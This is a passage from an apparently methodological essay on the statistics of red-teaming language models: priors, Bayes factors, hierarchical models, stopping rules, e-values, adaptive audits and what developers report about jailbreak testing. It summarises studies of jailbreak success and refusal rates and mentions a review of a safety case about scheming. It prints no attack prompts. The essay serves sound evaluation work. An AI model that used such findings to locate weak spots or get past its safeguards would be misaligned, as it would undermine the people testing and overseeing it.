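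A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior on the break rate acts like *a* breaks and *b* harmless responses from an earlier test. If the new test produces *k* breaks in *n* responses, the posterior mean is (*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

Testers who want to assume little usually choose between two priors. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), makes every rate equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight near 0 and 100%. It gives a rate below 0.1% a probability of 2%, twenty times as much as the uniform prior does. After the new model's clean result, the two lead to these posteriors:

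| | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | Beta(1, 521) | Beta(0.5, 520.5) |
| Mean | 0.19% | 0.10% |
| 95% upper limit | 0.57% | 0.37% |
| Probability that the true rate is above 0.1% | 59% | 31% |
| Probability that the true rate is above 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

With a uniform prior, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/521), which is also the exact bound for a test with one more prompt and no successful attacks. The Jeffreys prior gives a limit about a third lower from the same data.

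*Don't Pass@k* points out that if every model faces the same number of prompts, ranking them by posterior mean under a uniform prior gives the same order as ranking them by observed rate. The order can change when the numbers differ. The posterior mean is 8.3% for a model with no breaks in 10 prompts and 0.96% for the old model, which had 4 breaks in 520. Observed rates would instead rank the barely tested model as safer.

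### What a credible interval means

A 95% credible interval contains the true rate with 95% probability, provided the prior and the statistical model are right. For the old model, the uniform prior gives an interval from 0.31% to 1.95%, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

Readers often want such a probability because it answers their question directly. A regulator with a limit of 0.1% can ask how likely the new model is to exceed it, and under the uniform prior the probability is 59%. A model at exactly 0.1% would also pass the 520-prompt test 59% of the time, but the two figures match only because of the choice of prior. Under the Jeffreys prior, the probability that the new model exceeds the limit is 31%, while the pass rate is still 59%.

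Posteriors can also give the probability that one model is safer than another. Bowyer and colleagues do this by drawing many pairs of rates, one from each model's posterior, and counting how often the first is lower. In the running example, the probability that the new model is safer is 97% under uniform priors and about 98.5% under Jeffreys priors.

This probability sounds far more convincing than the p-value of 0.125, but the calculation gives zero probability to the patch having had no effect, because two continuous distributions almost never produce exactly equal rates. The result is only the probability that the patched model is the safer one, assuming that one of them is. A developer who thinks the patch may have had no effect needs a method that gives "no difference" some probability of its own, such as a Bayes factor.

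### From two fixed rates to a Bayes factor

Unlike a likelihood ratio for two fixed rates, a Bayes factor allows a hypothesis to cover a range of rates. The tester averages the probability of the data over that range, weighted by the prior. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, call the Bayes factor an integrated likelihood ratio.

In the running example, four prompts broke only one of the models, and all four broke the old one. Let *s* be the long-run share of such one-sided breaks that fall on the old model. If the models are equally easy to break, *s* is 1/2 and the probability of the result is (1/2)^4, or 0.0625. If *s* could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, the average of *s*^4 is 1/5, and the Bayes factor is

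0.2 / 0.0625 = 3.2

If the developer allows only improvement, *s* runs from 1/2 to 1. The average probability rises to 0.3875 and the Bayes factor to 6.2.

Both Bayes factors are well below 16, the maximum, which belongs to the hypothesis that the new model never breaks. They are lower because the average includes shares near 1/2, which explain the result hardly better than "no difference" does. The version that gives 3.2 also includes shares near 0, which explain it much worse. A hypothesis that could have fit almost any result therefore has a lower Bayes factor when it fits this one. This partly answers Mayo's complaint about hypotheses built to fit the data, as long as the developer chose the prior before the test. Choosing "only improvement" after seeing which model did better would nearly double the Bayes factor.

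For *b* prompts that broke only the old model and *c* that broke only the new one, the uniform prior gives

Bayes factor = 2^(*b* + *c*) × *b*! × *c*! / (*b* + *c* + 1)!

If one prompt had broken only the new model, the Bayes factor would have fallen from 3.2 to 1.07, which is essentially no evidence. In the earlier example with 14 prompts against 2, the Bayes factor is 32.

Someone who started at even odds on whether the patch did anything would end at 3.2 to 1, a probability of 76%. This is consistent with the 97%, which was calculated on the assumption that the two models differ.

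### Why a vague alternative makes a clean result look decisive

Suppose the developer wants to show that the new model's rate is 0.1%. The probability of a clean result at that rate is 59.4%. The Bayes factor also depends on the alternative, and a developer with no particular alternative in mind might use a prior spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The average probability of a clean result under that prior is 1/521, so the Bayes factor is 0.594 × 521, or about 310. The last column of this table gives the 95% upper limit a tester would get by using each prior to estimate the rate.

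| Rates allowed by the alternative | Average probability of a clean result | Bayes factor for 0.1% | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100%, evenly | 0.19% | 310 | 0.57% |
| 0 to 100%, Jeffreys prior | 2.5% | 24 | 0.37% |
| 0 to 2%, evenly | 9.6% | 6.2 | 0.57% |
| 0 to 1%, evenly | 19% | 3.1 | 0.55% |
| 0 to 0.5%, evenly | 36% | 1.7 | 0.41% |

A uniform prior from 0 to 100% puts 98% of its weight on rates above 2%, where a clean result is practically impossible. The result therefore rules out nearly all of the alternative. But nobody who tests a safety-trained model on these prompts expects it to break half the time, so most of the Bayes factor of 310 comes from ruling out rates that nobody thought plausible.

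A prior that is harmless for estimating a rate can be badly misleading for testing a hypothesis. The first and third rows have the same upper limit, but their Bayes factors differ by a factor of 50. Rates above 2% drop out of the posterior almost completely, so including them in the prior doesn't affect the estimate. But including them leaves less prior weight on the lower rates that could have produced a clean result, and this changes the Bayes factor.

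A sensitivity analysis should give the Bayes factor for each alternative that an informed critic might defend, and the point at which the conclusion would change. In this example, the Bayes factor exceeds 10 only if the alternative allows rates above about 3.2%, so a regulator who never thought such rates plausible can disregard the value of 310. The analysis should also identify the prior specified in the test plan.

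### Words for Bayes factors

Harold Jeffreys, and later Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery, attached words to ranges of Bayes factors. Their grades start at these values:

| Jeffreys | Starts at | Kass and Raftery | Starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 3.2 | Positive | 3 |
| Strong | 10 | Strong | 20 |
| Very strong | 32 | Very strong | 150 |
| Decisive | 100 | | |

On Jeffreys's scale, the clean result is "decisive" evidence for a rate of 0.1% if the alternative is uniform from 0 to 100%. The evidence is "strong" if the alternative uses the Jeffreys prior, "substantial" if the alternative is uniform from 0 to 2%, and too weak for any of these grades if the upper limit is 1%. Readers can't tell from the grade alone which alternative was used.

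The words also leave out what is at stake. The earlier rule for setting a threshold from the prior odds and the costs of error also applies to Bayes factors, as Polson and colleagues show. If a false announcement of improvement would be ten times as bad as a missed one, a developer who starts at even odds needs a Bayes factor of 10. One who starts at 5 to 1 against the patch needs 50. Neither 3.2 nor 6.2 is enough in either case, whatever a scale calls them. (Statisticians who care about error rates object that a cutoff chosen this way doesn't by itself limit how often such announcements are false.)

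### Posteriors for refusal rates

In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) use Beta posteriors to estimate refusal rates. They repeatedly sampled responses from GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, to each of 100 harmful requests from the public JailbreakBench list. Each request had its own prior and posterior for the refusal rate. They drew from all 100 posteriors together to estimate the average refusal rate, the number of requests the model reliably refuses, and the lowest refusal rate for any request.

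The model refused most requests more than 95% of the time, but there was a 0.9 probability that it refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time. Kher and colleagues call this a systematic failure, since an attacker who repeats that request will get an answer on almost every attempt. The average refusal rate would hide this failure, and sampling one response per request would show that something failed but not how often. However, the study counted refusals, and an answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless to an attacker.

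Giving every prompt its own prior is risky when there are few responses per prompt. Suppose the developer in the running example gave each of the 520 prompts a separate uniform prior. After one harmless response, each prompt's posterior is Beta(1, 2), with a mean of 1/3. The new model's estimated average break rate would be 33%, even though it never broke in the test. With 50 harmless responses to every prompt, the estimate would still be 1.9%. A single uniform prior on one common rate gives 0.19% from the original 520 responses, but it assumes that every prompt is equally likely to break the model. A hierarchical model is a middle course between the two, which Kher and colleagues leave to future work.

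### Hierarchical models

In a hierarchical model, each prompt has its own break rate, drawn from a distribution shared by all the prompts. The tester estimates the centre and spread of that distribution from all the prompts at once. If the prompts have similar break rates, the estimated spread is small and the model pulls each prompt's estimate strongly towards the average. If the rates differ a lot, each estimate stays closer to the prompt's own data. Statisticians call this partial pooling, and they call the pull towards the average shrinkage.

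The same method works for attack categories, models and judges. Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) used it in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, a red-team study of four models that accept text and images. They took 363 English attack scenarios from an earlier study, had people translate them into Mexican Spanish, and ran each with and without an image. Nine raters for each language scored how harmful every response was, producing 52,272 ratings. In the regression for attack success, each scenario and each rater had a separate adjustment to the log-odds, drawn from a shared distribution. A lenient rater or an unusually effective scenario therefore distorts the comparison between models less than it would in a raw average.

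Pixtral Large was the most vulnerable model in English, where about 50% of its ratings counted as successful attacks, compared with 31% for Qwen Omni. In Spanish the order reversed, with 36% for Qwen Omni and 32% for Pixtral Large. Any rating above the lowest level of harm counted as a success. The regression cannot fully separate the effect of language from differences between raters, because no rater scored both languages. If the Spanish-speaking raters were all slightly more lenient, the models would look safer in Spanish. The reversal is harder to explain by leniency, because the same nine people rated both models within each language.

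Sometimes the tester doesn't know which prompts belong together. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray (2025) use numerical representations of the prompts' text to group them automatically, then fit a hierarchical model to the groups. On tests of resistance to attack, this lowered the average error of their estimates by 4% to 73%. The wide range suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the set of prompts.

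### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute has published a general framework and software for such models. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, arrange results in levels: repeated attempts belong to items, items to subdomains, subdomains to domains, and each AI model has results in all of them. The simplest version has one level of domains:

number correct in domain *j* ~ Binomial(*n*ⱼ, *p*ⱼ)

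log-odds of *p*ⱼ = *d*ⱼ

*d*ⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ)

The symbol ~ means "comes from this distribution". Each domain has its own level *d*ⱼ, and the levels cluster around an overall mean μ with a spread of σ. Because μ and σ also have priors, a computer estimates all the parameters together by drawing thousands of samples from their joint posterior.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated a success rate of 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%), and placed the overall level midway between the two. A simple average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. Similarly, in a red-team report with 50 prompts on weapons and 500 on insults, a simple average would mostly reflect the results on insults.

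Luettgau and colleagues say that the framework gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. This is sound in principle, because the estimate for a small group can draw on data from larger ones. Their small-data example had only ten attempts per task for each model and setting, but it covered 165 tasks and 11,650 results in total, so each estimate could draw on plenty of other data. They also compared how well different statistical models fitted the data, but did not check the estimates against known true rates. The example is therefore weak support for using the method on a red-team test with 15 campaigns and no similar data to pool them with.

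In that example, the AI models either succeeded every time or failed every time on most tasks. A statistical model that drew each task's success rate from a Beta distribution fitted much better than one that ignored this variation. This finding is useful for red-teamers because jailbreak prompts can behave the same way.

One of the framework's decision rules is unsafe. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that two models perform equivalently if the narrower of their 95% intervals lies inside the wider one. Under a uniform prior, a model with no breaks in ten prompts has an interval from 0 to about 24%, which contains the old model's whole interval. Under this rule, the two models would count as equivalent only because one test was tiny. A claim of equivalence requires a margin for how much the models may differ, and the posterior for the difference has to fall within it.

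### A category with no breaks

Suppose the old model's 520 prompts cover ten kinds of harm, with 52 prompts each. One category has two breaks, two categories have one each, and the other seven have none. Suppose also that the category rates come from a Beta distribution with a mean of 0.77%, the overall rate, and a weight equal to 100 prompts. The estimates are then:

| Breaks in the category | Observed rate | Estimate from a separate uniform prior | Estimate with partial pooling |
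|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 52 | 0% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| 1 of 52 | 1.9% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 2 of 52 | 3.8% | 5.6% | 1.8% |

Partial pooling raises the estimate for a category with no breaks above zero, because breaks in the other categories show that this model can break. It lowers the estimate for the worst category, because two breaks in 52 prompts could easily be due to chance. The separate priors give estimates that average 2.6% across the ten categories, more than three times the observed rate.

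The upper limit for a clean category falls even more, from 5.5% with a separate uniform prior to 1.7% with partial pooling. If one of the clean categories is biological weapons, most of that reassurance comes from 468 prompts about other harms. The lower limit is justified only if the developer had no reason beforehand to expect biology to differ from the other categories. Developers often have such a reason, since they may train and filter models separately for the most dangerous subjects. A report on a severe harm should therefore give the category's own limit next to the pooled one.

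The weight of 100 is also an assumption. A full hierarchical model would estimate it from how much the categories differ, but four breaks provide very little information about that, so the estimate would depend largely on the prior for the spread. In the HiBayES coding and reasoning example, that prior favours a spread of around 0.1 in log-odds, but the example had thousands of questions, easily enough data to outweigh it. With an average break rate of 0.77%, the same spread would put nearly every category's rate between 0.63% and 0.94% before anyone had looked at the category's own results.

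### Where priors could come from

Bowyer and colleagues prefer uniform priors, so that the error bars depend only on the test. They accept that an informative prior can give narrower intervals, but warn that the information behind it is often unreliable and the choice hard to justify. Luettgau and colleagues reply that a uniform prior is often unreasonable too, because testers usually know something about how a model will perform. The choice of prior hardly affects an upper limit from 520 prompts, but it greatly affects a Bayes factor or the estimates from a test with ten campaigns.

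Default priors from other kinds of test can be worse than uniform ones. The HiBayES examples use a Normal(0, 1) prior for an overall level in log-odds, which puts 95% of its probability on rates between 12% and 88%. That suits a knowledge test. If the developer used it for the new model's break rate, the most probable log-odds after 520 clean prompts would correspond to a rate of 0.9%, which is higher than the upper limit from the uniform prior. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating results from the prior before using it. The developer would then see the problem, because nearly every simulated test of 520 prompts would have more than 50 breaks.

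Earlier models are a natural source. Ford and colleagues used the scenarios that Van Doren and Ford had tried on the previous generation, which makes it possible to check how well the old rates would have predicted the new ones. The study's headline comparison sets English results for the old models against English and Spanish results combined for the new ones. In English alone, the success rates were:

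| Model family | Previous generation | New generation |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral | 62% | 50% |
| Qwen | 39% | 31% |
| GPT | 19% | 18% |
| Claude | 11% | 11% |

The order stayed the same, and two of the four rates hardly moved. GPT's average was also stable, but its rate for text-only attacks fell from 30% to 18%, while its rate for attacks with images rose from 8% to 19%. A prior based on the previous model should therefore be much wider than that model's interval, especially for a single type of attack.

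A developer can widen a prior based on earlier results by counting each one as a fraction of a new result. Starting from a uniform prior, the developer could add the old model's 4 breaks and 516 harmless responses at full weight, at a tenth of their weight, or not at all. After the new model's clean result, the 95% upper limits on its break rate would be 0.88%, 0.65% and 0.57%, respectively. The old model's breaks make the new one look riskier. That is reasonable if the patch was minor but too harsh if the developer rebuilt the safeguards.

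Luettgau and colleagues suggest storing the posterior from each evaluation as a prior for the next, either within a company or openly. For red-teaming, the stored campaigns would have to include unpublished ones. If developers share only the campaigns in which their models did well, the prior will be too optimistic. It will also go out of date whenever attackers find a new method.

Experts can supply a prior where there are no earlier data, for example by estimating how many clean prompts their confidence in the safeguards is equivalent to. These numbers can be hard to defend. The outside reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) weighed the evidence with likelihoods but left the figures out of their main text, calling the assignments "highly subjective".

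### When the developer and the regulator disagree

Kaur wants laboratories to publish the prior odds and loss ratio behind any evidence threshold. Publishing them lets others challenge the prior, but it doesn't settle whose prior should be used.

The decision to release a model should use the regulator's prior. The developer gains from an optimistic prior, and the public bears much of the harm if that prior is wrong. The developer knows more about the model and may have good reasons to think that a patch worked. It can present those reasons to the regulator as evidence, such as test results from before and after the patch, without asking the regulator to share the developer's confidence.

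Disagreement over the prior often won't affect the decision. Suppose the developer uses a uniform prior and gets an upper limit of 0.57%, while the regulator gives the old model's results full weight and gets 0.88%. Both accept the new model if the threshold is 1%, but only the developer accepts it if the threshold is 0.6%. The regulator would need about 1,080 clean prompts, instead of 520, to reach an upper limit of 0.57%, but running the extra 560 is much easier than agreeing on a prior.

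Bayesian updating works only if enough clean prompts could change a regulator's mind. A regulator who starts with odds of a million to one against a model has in effect decided before the test, as has a developer who starts with the same odds in its favour. Each should state before the test how many clean prompts or breaks would reverse their decision.

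## Testing that adapts and stops when it finds something

Human red-teamers rarely work from a fixed list of prompts, which would make it easy to stick to a number of attempts set in advance. They choose each attack based on the model's last response, and they stop when an attack succeeds, when the money runs out or when repeated failure wears them down. Fixed-sample tests assume that the tester chose the number of attempts beforehand and that no attempt's chance of success depends on earlier results, and a typical campaign violates both assumptions.

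Stopping at the first success inflates the average reported success rate. Suppose every attempt has a 1% chance of breaking the model and each tester stops at the first break. The average campaign takes 100 attempts, but the average reported rate (one break divided by the number of attempts) is 4.7%, because testers who succeed early report much higher rates, such as 33% for a break on the third attempt.

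Repeatedly checking the results causes a similar problem. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model's break rate is below 1%, calculates the p-value after every prompt, and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05. That happens after 299 prompts with no breaks, or after 473 with one. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the developer will wrongly announce success 7.6% of the time within a budget of 520 prompts, and about 11% of the time within 773. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a false announcement is certain with an unlimited budget.

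### One break in 520 attempts

Suppose a tester makes 520 attempts and the only break comes on the last one. The null hypothesis is that the true rate is 1%, and the developer hopes to show that it is lower. The p-value depends on what the tester was planning to do:

| Plan | Results at least as favourable to the developer | Calculation | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make 520 attempts whatever happens | No breaks or one break in 520 | 0.99^520 + 520 × 0.01 × 0.99^519 | 0.034 |
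| Stop at the first break | First break on attempt 520 or later | 0.99^519 | 0.005 |

At a significance level of 1%, the developer can reject the null hypothesis under the second plan but not under the first, although the transcripts are identical. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives a textbook version with three successes in 12 trials and a null hypothesis that the success rate is at least 50%. The p-value is 0.073 if the experimenter planned 12 trials and 0.033 if they planned to stop at the third success, so the two plans lead to different conclusions even at the usual 5% level.

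The likelihood ratio for any two rates is the same under both plans. The probability of one break is 520 × *p* × (1 − *p*)^519 under the first plan and *p* × (1 − *p*)^519 under the second. The factor of 520 is the number of positions where the break could have fallen, and it cancels from the ratio because it doesn't depend on *p*. The result favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by 6.8 to 1.

### Does the stopping plan matter?

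Likelihoodists and Bayesians conclude that the stopping rule is irrelevant to the evidence. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) traces this principle to the statistician George Barnard in the 1940s and shows that the stopping rule drops out of the posterior odds, just as the 520 did.

*Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020) explains that the principle holds only for "non-informative" stopping rules. A tester may stop because of the results so far, the budget or the time of day, as long as the decision reveals nothing about the break rate beyond what the results show. The decision is informative if the tester gives up because a colleague has privately tried the same attacks thousands of times without success, since the tester's own counts leave out that evidence.

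The best argument for ignoring the plan is that a tester's intentions can't change what the model did. Chugg and colleagues illustrate the trouble with p-values using a clinical trial planned for 50 patients. The researchers get a p-value of 0.1 and tell their boss only that the result is promising but not conclusive. The boss offers to pay for 30 more patients, then hears the actual figure and withdraws the offer. The trial ends with 50 patients as planned, but the p-value is no longer valid because the boss would have extended the trial if the first results had been different. Someone reading a red-team report can rarely know what a manager would have done in other circumstances, but they don't need to know this to calculate the likelihood ratio.

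In 1962, Allan Birnbaum gave a theoretical argument that the stopping plan is irrelevant. It starts from two principles that many people accept even though they reject its conclusion. One is that evidence depends only on the experiment someone actually ran, even if they chose it by tossing a coin. The other is that a summary containing all the information about the unknown rate is as good as the full data. Statisticians still dispute whether the conclusion follows, and Mayo argues that it doesn't.

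In *Severe Testing*, Mayo instead holds that data support a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that would probably have exposed any flaws. On this view, a tester who carries on until the result looks good has run a test that a false claim could easily pass. Mayo adds in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (2013) that treating such a result like one from a fixed sample ignores relevant information.

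Mayo's strongest example combines optional stopping with a flexible alternative hypothesis. If the tester always compares the null hypothesis with whichever alternative fits best so far, and keeps collecting data, the likelihood ratio will eventually pass any threshold even though the null hypothesis is true. Similarly, with some uniform priors, a tester can keep collecting data until the 95% Bayesian interval excludes the true value. Mayo notes that James Berger and Robert Wolpert, leading defenders of the opposing view, admit this.

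Likelihoodists can answer that the probability of misleading evidence is bounded when the tester names two rates in advance. If the true rate is 1%, the probability of ever seeing a likelihood ratio of *k* or more in favour of 0.5% is at most 1/*k*, however the tester decides to stop. A ratio of 6.8 or more would therefore occur in at most 15% of campaigns. Mayo accepts this bound but objects that it holds only when the tester names two exact hypotheses beforehand and one of them is true.

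That objection is too broad. Chugg and colleagues show that a Bayes factor keeps the same protection when the null hypothesis is a single value and the tester fixes the prior for the alternative in advance, even if the alternative covers a range of rates. Mayo is right about alternatives chosen to fit the data, and Bayes factors can also lose the protection when the null hypothesis covers a range. A developer who specifies a single-value null and the prior beforehand can therefore ignore the stopping plan when calculating the evidence. The report should still state the plan, since it takes one sentence and some readers will want it.

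In a 2025 talk, *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?*, Mayo accepts some searches that continue until they succeed. Police can legitimately search a DNA database until they find a match, because they know someone left the DNA and have a reliable way to identify the source. Similarly, a jailbreak found after 10,000 failures is no less real because the search was long, provided the tester can reproduce it and people confirm that the response is harmful. But searching for the moment when a model looks safest can mislead, because chance alone will often produce one.

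### Evidence as winnings

An e-value keeps the error control that Mayo wants and lets the tester stop at any time. It is the amount a gambler has after starting with 1 and betting against the null hypothesis, at odds that give no expected profit if that hypothesis is true. A large e-value is therefore evidence against the hypothesis.

In the running example, the developer bets against the hypothesis that the two models are equally easy to break. The bet is that the new model breaks half as often, so that two in three one-sided breaks fall on the old model instead of one in two. The payouts are the likelihood ratios:

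- A break on the old model only multiplies the stake by (2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3.
- A break on the new model only multiplies it by (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3.

If the models are equal, the average multiplier is (4/3 + 2/3)/2 = 1, so the bet is fair. The four breaks on the old model increase the stake from 1 to (4/3)^4, or about 3.2. This is the same likelihood ratio as earlier, but the betting method also provides a guarantee about errors.

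A tester can reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level whenever the gambler's holding reaches 20. Suppose that the null hypothesis is true, so the bet is fair, and that the gambler starts with 1 and plans to quit on reaching 20. If the gambler reached 20 more than 5% of the time, the average final holding would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, and the bet would be profitable. No choice of when to quit can make a fair bet profitable, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. This result is Ville's inequality.

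The developer's winnings of 3.2 are well short of 20. Ten breaks on the old model would give 17.8 and eleven would give 23.7, so the developer needs eleven if none fall on the new model. At the rate seen so far, that would take about 1,430 prompts. A bolder bet can win faster but loses more when it is wrong:

| Bet about the new model | Multiplier for a break on the old model only | Multiplier for a break on the new model only | Consecutive wins needed to reach 20 |
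|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks half as often | 1.33 | 0.67 | 11 |
| Breaks a tenth as often | 1.82 | 0.18 | 6 |
| Never breaks | 2 | 0 | 5 |

The developer has to choose the bet before seeing the result being bet on. With the largest possible bet, a single break on the new model loses everything, and no later success can win it back.

In the case of one break in 520 attempts, a developer who uses the same method to bet on a rate of 0.5% against a null hypothesis of 1% ends with 6.8 under either stopping plan, which is not enough to reject 1%. Both p-values were below 0.05, so a test that allows stopping at any time needs more evidence. With this bet, rejecting a rate of 1% takes 595 consecutive harmless responses, about twice the 299 that a fixed test requires.

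Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, explain part of this drawback by comparing tests based on e-values with adaptive clinical trials. Clinical researchers have used adaptive trials for more than 30 years to change the sample size or even the treatment after seeing early results. Brannath and Fischer prove that the two approaches are formally equivalent, and note that researchers usually design them for different purposes. An adaptive trial aims to use the whole 5% allowance for false alarms. A test based on e-values often leaves some of it unused, but in exchange its result remains useful even if the test is inconclusive. Our developer can report the 3.2, and another team can test fresh prompts a year later and multiply it by their own winnings. They would need about 6.3 to reach 20.

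This suits evaluations that end for practical reasons. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI models understand financial charts, notes that budget limits, interim results and the withdrawal of a model routinely cut evaluations short. Its method adjusts the size of each bet based on earlier results, and the guarantee still holds if the budget runs out. The method doesn't treat related items as independent. Red-teamers should likewise bet on prompts that share a template as a group, because separate bets may no longer be fair.

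Low winnings don't show that the null hypothesis is true. Chugg and colleagues point out that a gambler who never risks anything finishes with exactly 1 whether or not the null is true. Two analysts can also get different e-values from the same data by betting differently, so the test plan should specify the bet.

### Testing the model and the auditor

An adaptive tester looks for weak spots, so the observed break rate doesn't estimate the model's average break rate. To find out what this kind of search can establish, Zhou and colleagues define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of all inputs (5% in their experiments) and on which the system's accuracy is below a chosen threshold. They then test two null hypotheses together.

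The null hypothesis is that the system has no failure mode. The auditor picks a suspicious group, draws a case from it and bets that the system will do badly. If the accuracy threshold is 85% and the auditor bets that accuracy in the group is only 70%, each wrong answer doubles the stake and each correct one cuts it by 18%. The auditor can use all earlier results to choose the next group. If the stake reaches 20 times its starting value, the auditor rejects the null and concludes that a failure mode exists.

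If the winnings never reach 20, the system may be robust or the auditor may have looked in the wrong places. The auditor's null hypothesis is therefore that the search strategy will reach a failure mode within a budget of *m* cases and choose only failing groups from then on. Bets against this hypothesis win when the system answers correctly, and the system passes this audit if the winnings from those bets reach 20.

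The budget sets a deadline for the auditor to find a failure, and a larger budget makes the audit stricter. Without a deadline, the auditor could always claim that a failure was a few cases away. Zhou and colleagues prove that before case *m*, no test of the auditor's null that is valid at every stopping time can have more power than its false-alarm rate, because a search that has found nothing by case 30 might still succeed by case 40. Betting against the auditor's null therefore starts at case *m*, while betting against the model's null starts at the first case.

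At most one of the two nulls can be true, so the tester doesn't need to correct for running two tests. But both are false if the system has a failure mode that the auditor never finds. Passing the system is then correct in the sense that this auditor's search failed, but the system isn't robust. A pass shows robustness only if the auditor's strategy is certain to converge on a failure mode whenever one exists, and even then the proof holds only as the budget grows without limit. Zhou and colleagues warn against basing broad claims of robustness on weak audits.

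Their first experiment used GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. They simulated a system's right and wrong answers so they knew where the weakness was. Accuracy in biology and physics was always at or above the 85% threshold, while accuracy in chemistry ranged from 25–40% in the worst version to 92–96% in a version with no failure mode. They ran 100 audits in each setting, with up to 250 cases per audit. An auditor given the weak group in advance could detect the failure in 15 to 25 cases. An auditor that had to learn which group was weak from the questions did less well but still found failures much more often than auditors with fixed sampling plans, which frequently passed systems that had a failure mode.

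The second experiment audited a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Human experts had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with them 88% of the time overall, above the threshold of 83%, but its accuracy was below the threshold in 11 of the 28 categories and as low as 58% in one. The adaptive auditor learned to sample the weak categories more often (the correlation between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled was −0.84). It detected the problem more often than every fixed-plan auditor except one that was given the weak categories in advance.

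These results support using the method to find fairly common failures, but a rare jailbreak would affect far fewer prompts than the failures in these tests. Under the 5% definition, a failure mode in a list of 520 prompts must cover at least 26, whereas the old model in the running example broke on four. A dangerous jailbreak might work only with one unusual wording. The audit could pass a model with that weakness even if the auditor were excellent, because so small a group doesn't count as a failure mode. A tester could lower the 5% threshold, but the auditor would then have to find a much smaller group of prompts.

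Stricter thresholds also require more data. If the auditor bets that the failure rate is half the permitted maximum, a system with an 85% accuracy threshold can pass with 36 consecutive correct answers once the budget is spent. With a permitted break rate of 1%, passing on the same kind of bet takes 595 consecutive harmless responses. Red-teamers also usually write their own prompts, so they can't tell what share of real inputs those prompts represent. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a failure found this way may cover less than 5% of inputs. They tested only automated auditors and leave human ones to future work.

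### One campaign, one trial

Under Kaur's rule, an adaptive campaign is one trial, no matter how many prompts it uses. A poor choice at the start can make the next 99 attempts useless, so 100 failed attempts in one campaign may reflect a single mistake.

This rule greatly reduces what a failed campaign can show. If an evaluator counts 100 failed prompts from one campaign as independent trials, the upper bound on the break rate is 3.0%. Under the rule, they count as one failed campaign, and the upper bound on the rate at which such campaigns succeed is 95%. Five failed campaigns lower that bound to 45%, ten lower it to 26%, and 59 lower it to 5%. Kaur calls counting prompts instead of campaigns the most likely way to misuse the framework in the evaluator's favour.

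A few campaigns can still provide strong evidence if they usually succeed against unsafe models and rarely succeed against safe ones. With Kaur's hypothetical success rates of 90% against unsafe models and 10% against safe ones, each failed campaign favours "safe" by 9 to 1. In a bet against the hypothesis that the model is unsafe, two failed campaigns turn a stake of 1 into 81, which exceeds the 20 needed to reject that hypothesis at the 5% level. But the 90% has to come from a positive control, and the second campaign has to be a real repetition of the first.

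Nothing may carry over between campaigns, so a new operator shouldn't have the previous one's notes, transcripts or promising prompts, and the team must clear an automated attacker's memory. Two red-teamers who swap ideas in a chat channel are running a single campaign. Restarting an automated attacker with a new seed is a fair repetition if the claim is about that attacker. If the claim is about skilled human attackers in general, the team needs several people who work separately.

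Kaur's rule is compatible with e-values, which can rise or fall with every attempt, because the two apply to different questions. Suppose the null hypothesis is that no attempt has more than a 1% chance of success, whatever the tester has already learned. Bets on individual attempts are then valid, and several breaks in one campaign can be enough to reject that hypothesis. But a long run of failures in the same campaign can't show that the model would resist another attacker, because all the failures may come from one person's choice of approach. To find out, the team has to let other people start afresh.

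## What developers publish and what regulators can use

Readers can distinguish a hundred prompts in one campaign from a hundred separate campaigns only if the developer publishes what it counted. Kaur reviewed nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released between 2023 and May 2025, from the GPT-4 technical report to the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Only one result in the nine documents included the exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials. That result is presumably Claude 2's 4 harmful cases in 328 prompts, the only such count Kaur quotes. None of the documents gave the correlation between trials. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and most of the models it covers are now long out of date.

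*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) had already observed that developers reported results on a narrow and idiosyncratic set of benchmarks. It cited a survey that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. Evaluations of leading models had used only 12 of them by March 2024. Outside tests by the UK's institute didn't help anyone judge a particular model, because it published results for five models without naming them.

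### Recent claims from Anthropic

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports in its executive summary that the company has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. To interpret this result, a reader needs to know how many independent campaigns looked for such a jailbreak and how often the same testers find one in a model known to have it. If only a handful of campaigns were run and all failed, the underlying success rate per campaign could still be high.

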